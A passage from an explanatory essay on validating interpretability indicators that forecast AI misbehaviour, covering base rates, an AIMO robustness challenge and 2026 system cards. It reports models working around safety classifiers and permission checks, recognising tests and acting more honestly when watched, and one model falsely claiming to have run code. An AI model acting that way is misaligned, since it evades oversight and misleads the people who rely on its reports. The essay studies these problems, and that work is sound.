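| Weights and familiar inputs | Attention patterns, activations, sharpness, ablation | The model tracks nesting when it classifies familiar strings |
| Weights and new inputs without answers | The steps behind each new answer | These answers are more likely to be wrong than those |
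| Results from siblings | Success rates and fitted forecasts | Most models like this one follow the nested rule |

Anyone who has a model's weights can also run it on any text they write, though they may not know what inputs it will receive in use. Measurements of the weights alone are therefore most useful for screening, such as picking out unusual models from hundreds of published ones. Someone still has to run those models to learn what they do.

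An investigator can study how a model answers familiar inputs, but applying the findings to unfamiliar inputs requires assuming that the same mechanism will work the same way there. In Li and colleagues' study, that assumption failed for a quarter of the sign-matching heads, which changed what they attended to on the out-of-distribution (OOD) strings.

An investigator who has new inputs without answers doesn't need that assumption, because they can look at the model's activations on those inputs. Huang and colleagues' methods take this approach.

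Test results from sibling models can turn an observation into a probability, and they can be combined with any of the other three kinds of access. For example, an investigator with 179 tested siblings can count how many of those with a head that tracks nesting follow the nested rule. None of the four kinds of access supports the claim that a model will never behave in a certain way.

### The argument for looking inside

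The case for internal evaluation usually takes this form:

1. Tests cannot cover everything a model will meet in use.
2. The weights determine what the model does on every input.
3. Inspecting the weights can therefore reveal what the tests miss.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 completions, a tester needs about 30,000 random samples that resemble real use for a 95% chance of seeing it, since $0.9999^{30{,}000} \approx 0.05$.

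Models can also detect that they are being tested. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, on scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail or attempted murder. The model's output often described the scenarios as an evaluation. Anthropic did not publish the full results because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in similar real situations.

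The second premise is true of a network but not of a whole product. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so a measurement of the weights would be the same for both. But when certain safeguards block a request, Fable 5.1 passes it to an older model. Anthropic repeated some of its behavioural tests with the safeguards on and found that these handovers made the results slightly worse on several measures.

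The conclusion does not follow if inspecting the weights means computing a summary statistic. Write $B(w)$ for the behaviour of a network with weights $w$, and $s(w)$ for the statistic. The second premise says that $w$ determines $B$. To read the behaviour from the statistic, an investigator needs a stronger condition:

$$s(w) = s(w') \;\Rightarrow\; B(w) = B(w')$$

for any two networks that training might produce. Even a good indicator violates this. Among Li and colleagues' deeper bracket classifiers, 4% of the models with a head that tracked nesting still accepted at least half of the badly nested strings.

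A behaviour may still be more common at some values of the statistic than at others. This weaker claim is about a correlation across models, and the second premise gives no reason to believe it. Only results from other models can establish it, so an argument based on one model's weights also depends on how related models behaved.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 2% of models are bad, meaning that they would behave harmfully in use. An indicator flags 90% of the bad models and 10% of the good ones. Here is what happens to 1,000 models:

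| | Bad | Good | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | about 16% |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | about 0.2% |

Most flagged models are good, because good models are much more common than bad ones. A flag is a reason to examine a model more closely, but a developer who scrapped every flagged model would throw away about five good ones for each bad one. If a model isn't flagged, the risk that it is bad falls from 2% to 0.2%. Whether 0.2% is low enough depends on how much damage a bad model could do.

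The same calculation works for a single model if the investigator starts from the odds that it is bad:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{0.90}{0.10}$$

A flag changes the odds that a model is bad from 1:49 to 9:49, which is again a probability of about 16%. If half of all models were bad, the same flag would mean a 90% chance that the model is bad. To interpret a flag, the investigator therefore needs to know both how accurate the indicator is and how common bad models are.

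### One model and no siblings

Li and colleagues could estimate such rates for their indicator because they had trained and tested many small models. The developer of a frontier model has only that one model, and its predecessors differ from it in size, data and training methods.

Testing a modest number of models gives only a rough estimate of how often an indicator detects bad ones. If it flags 18 of 20 models known to be bad, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The estimate also applies to a new model only if that model resembles the ones already tested. If the indicator flags 30% of good models in the new model's family instead of 10%, the chance that a flagged model is bad falls from 16% to about 6%.

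A developer can make bad models on purpose and check whether the indicator catches them. This gives a detection rate for deliberate flaws, which may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. The test can't show how common bad models are, because the developer chose how many to make.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) faces this problem when it claims that undetected severe misalignment that broadly affects a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It supports the claim with experience of earlier Anthropic models, experience with adversarially designed training, an examination of the training the models actually received, and the alignment assessment. The appeal to earlier models depends on newer models resembling them, and the report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

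An investigator with only one model can still study thousands of its answers. Huang and colleagues could measure how often their scores caught a wrong answer without training any other models. But such rates do not measure how likely the model is to have a harmful tendency that the graded inputs never bring out.

### Training towards the indicator

A developer who learns that an indicator has flagged a model will want to get rid of the flag. One way is to train several models and discard the flagged ones. As long as the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, this is harmless, and about 0.2% of the remaining models will be bad.

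Adjusting the training until the indicator no longer flags a problem is riskier, because the indicator may change while the model's behaviour stays the same. For example, rescaling the weights can lower the weight norm without changing any output. Stronger weight decay also lowers the norm, but it seems to have made Nakai and colleagues' image classifiers more vulnerable to distortion.

Suppose that training towards the indicator makes bad models pass as often as good ones. The indicator now flags 10% of both, so 2% of models are bad whether they are flagged or not. A flag no longer helps identify bad models, but someone who tracked only the share of models flagged could easily miss the change, because that share has fallen only from 11.6% to 10%.

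Training a model towards an internal quantity can also improve its behaviour, as it did when Nandi and colleagues penalised computation that was not tree-like. After such training, though, a high tree score is partly a result of the penalty. Developers who want an indicator to serve as independent evidence have to keep it out of the training objective, and preferably avoid using it to choose between training runs.

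### How to validate an indicator

The four tests of an indicator set out at the beginning can be turned into a procedure.

An investigator should begin by writing down the prediction, including the layers to measure, the threshold and the behaviour to forecast. If they try twenty independent, useless indicators that each have a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the geometry of a model's representations in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. A researcher who wants to forecast a failure from how two concepts overlap could measure the angle between them, the number of dimensions they occupy or a distance between distributions. These measures give different predictions, so the researcher has to commit to one.

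The models used to test an indicator should have equal in-distribution accuracy but different out-of-distribution behaviour. Otherwise the indicator may only be detecting which models have learned the task. Qin and colleagues' question-formation networks and Li and colleagues' bracket classifiers both meet this condition.

The indicator has to improve a forecast that already uses more easily obtained information, such as the training settings, the composition of the training data, the training loss and the model's confidence in its answers. An indicator that beats chance, or even beats each of these separately, may still add nothing to a forecast that combines them.

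Finally, the investigator should leave whole families of models out of the fitting and forecast how those models generalise. Random splits make the test too easy because they put close relatives of every test model in the fitting set. In Li and colleagues' study, random splits made the training settings look far more useful than they were.

The results should include the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold. Most of the studies discussed so far report correlations or rankings, which help compare indicators but can't be used to calculate how likely a flagged model is to generalise poorly.

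### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee and colleagues think that interpretability, the study of how models work internally, could become a form of evaluation in its own right. It could help developers repair known failures, find faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and anticipate failures that no test has yet revealed. For this, they argue, its claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods against these standards:

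| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a dictionary of features | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks, which make a model decide by way of concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing, which trains classifiers to read information from activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

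The ratings are broad judgements. Those in the attention row are fair for the common practice of showing a heat map of attention weights and telling a story about it. They are too harsh for the attention heads in Li and colleagues' study, which met a precise definition and predicted the rules of held-out models well above chance.

Inspecting a model on familiar inputs can fail to show what a neuron detects, as an example from Lee and colleagues illustrates. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose that in its training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that one neuron causes the model to choose the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it might detect men, in which case its effect is not a sign of bias.

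The two readings of the neuron agree on every sentence in the training data. Even after examining the inside of the model, an investigator still has to test it on an OOD input to tell them apart, using a sentence about a woman who is a doctor or a man who is not. This is the same ambiguity as in the question-formation task, except that it concerns a neuron instead of the whole network.

Looking inside the model may still have shown the investigator which test to run. Lee and colleagues imagine that nobody has yet thought of gender bias in translation. A researcher who found that the model's features for gender and profession were entangled could write sentences that separate the two and discover the bias. This addresses the first premise of the argument for looking inside better than a summary statistic does, because it helps with inputs that nobody had thought to include. However, the example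 is hypothetical, and Lee and colleagues mention several obstacles. For instance, researchers used chat data to identify a feature for refusing requests, but it failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

### A competition to find brittle reasoning

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, set up a public test of whether internal signals can predict how well a correct answer holds up. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. Entrants receive a problem $X$, a model $M$ that solves it, and a type of change $\Delta$ to the problem. They have to predict one of two labels:

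- 0 (not robust) if the model gets most of the changed versions wrong.
- 1 (robust) otherwise.

Mathematicians produce the changed versions by writing each solution as a short program. One problem, for example, gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment. The program calculates the correct answer for other side lengths, so the organisers can generate as many versions as they like. They can also reword the problem, rename its variables, insert irrelevant facts or typing errors, or remove a premise so that no solution exists.

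Such changes can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In examples that the organisers selected, rewording one problem cut the accuracy of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, from 100% to 60%. Renaming the variables or objects in another cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, from 60% to 20%.

The plan was for 150 development problems and 30 secret ones for the final test. With at least eight models for each problem, that makes roughly 1,200 development cases and 240 test cases. Entrants may use weights, activations, token probabilities and other statistics of the model's behaviour, so a method could win without relying on the model's internals.

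Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier that read the activations at the last token of the problem scored 58.4% (±7.5 points). One that used signals of the model's confidence while it wrote out its reasoning scored 69.2% (±10.1 points). The activation score is hardly distinguishable from guessing, even though it comes from the best-performing layer. A more elaborate internal method would need to beat the confidence signals to be worth using.

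The design of the AIMO Interpretability Challenge meets most of the conditions for validating an indicator. The final problems are secret, the model's original answer is always correct, and there are baselines for comparison. But the public validation data cover every type of model in the secret test. A method could do well partly by learning which models tend to be brittle, so a high score would not show that it works on a new type of model. The challenge's website lists the workshop for 11 December 2026.

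### What developers report

In their 2026 system cards, the main developers use internal measurements alongside behavioural tests, not in place of them. Anthropic wrote in September that an alignment assessment is valuable only if it reliably indicates how the model will behave in the circumstances of interest. It added that a clever enough model might fool the tests by hiding its intentions, and gave this as a reason to look at the model's internals.

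A natural language autoencoder takes a model's activations at one token and describes them in words. A second AI system, based on Claude, read these descriptions alongside the transcript and looked for places where they differed from what the model had written. In one case, the model rewrote a computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one version had won decisively in its runs, although the model had no way to run code. The description of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

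This helps explain a false statement, but it is not a forecast. Behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, and the activations came from an early version of the model. Anthropic gives no figure for how often similar descriptions appear in ordinary transcripts, so readers cannot work out a false-alarm rate. The behavioural side of the assessment was much larger. An automated audit alone ran about 4,100 investigations, most with many conversations. The section on the model's internals reports no weight norms or measures of attention.

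Anthropic has also monitored activations at large scale on transcripts from reinforcement learning, according to its April card for Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, notes that an early tool for putting activations into words could produce false descriptions, so repeated mentions of a concept were stronger evidence than a single one.

Some internal measurements help to interpret behavioural tests. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic looks for signs in the activations that a model believes it is being tested without saying so, suppresses them, and checks whether the behaviour changes. This still requires running the test twice, with and without the suppression. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that the suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than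 in earlier models. If so, the ordinary test may have made Opus 4.7 look more honest than it is when it does not suspect a test.

The pattern continued in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's next card, has a section on the model's internals alongside those on the automated behavioural audit, tests of sandbox escapes and testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

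OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring what its models write and do. For GPT-6 Astra, it lists monitoring of complete task records, including the model's written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. In a note added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. The same update clarifies which evaluations OpenAI built after training. This matters because a model may pass a test it was trained for without having learned the behaviour the test is meant to measure, which is also the reason to keep an indicator out of training.

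In its September card, Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.
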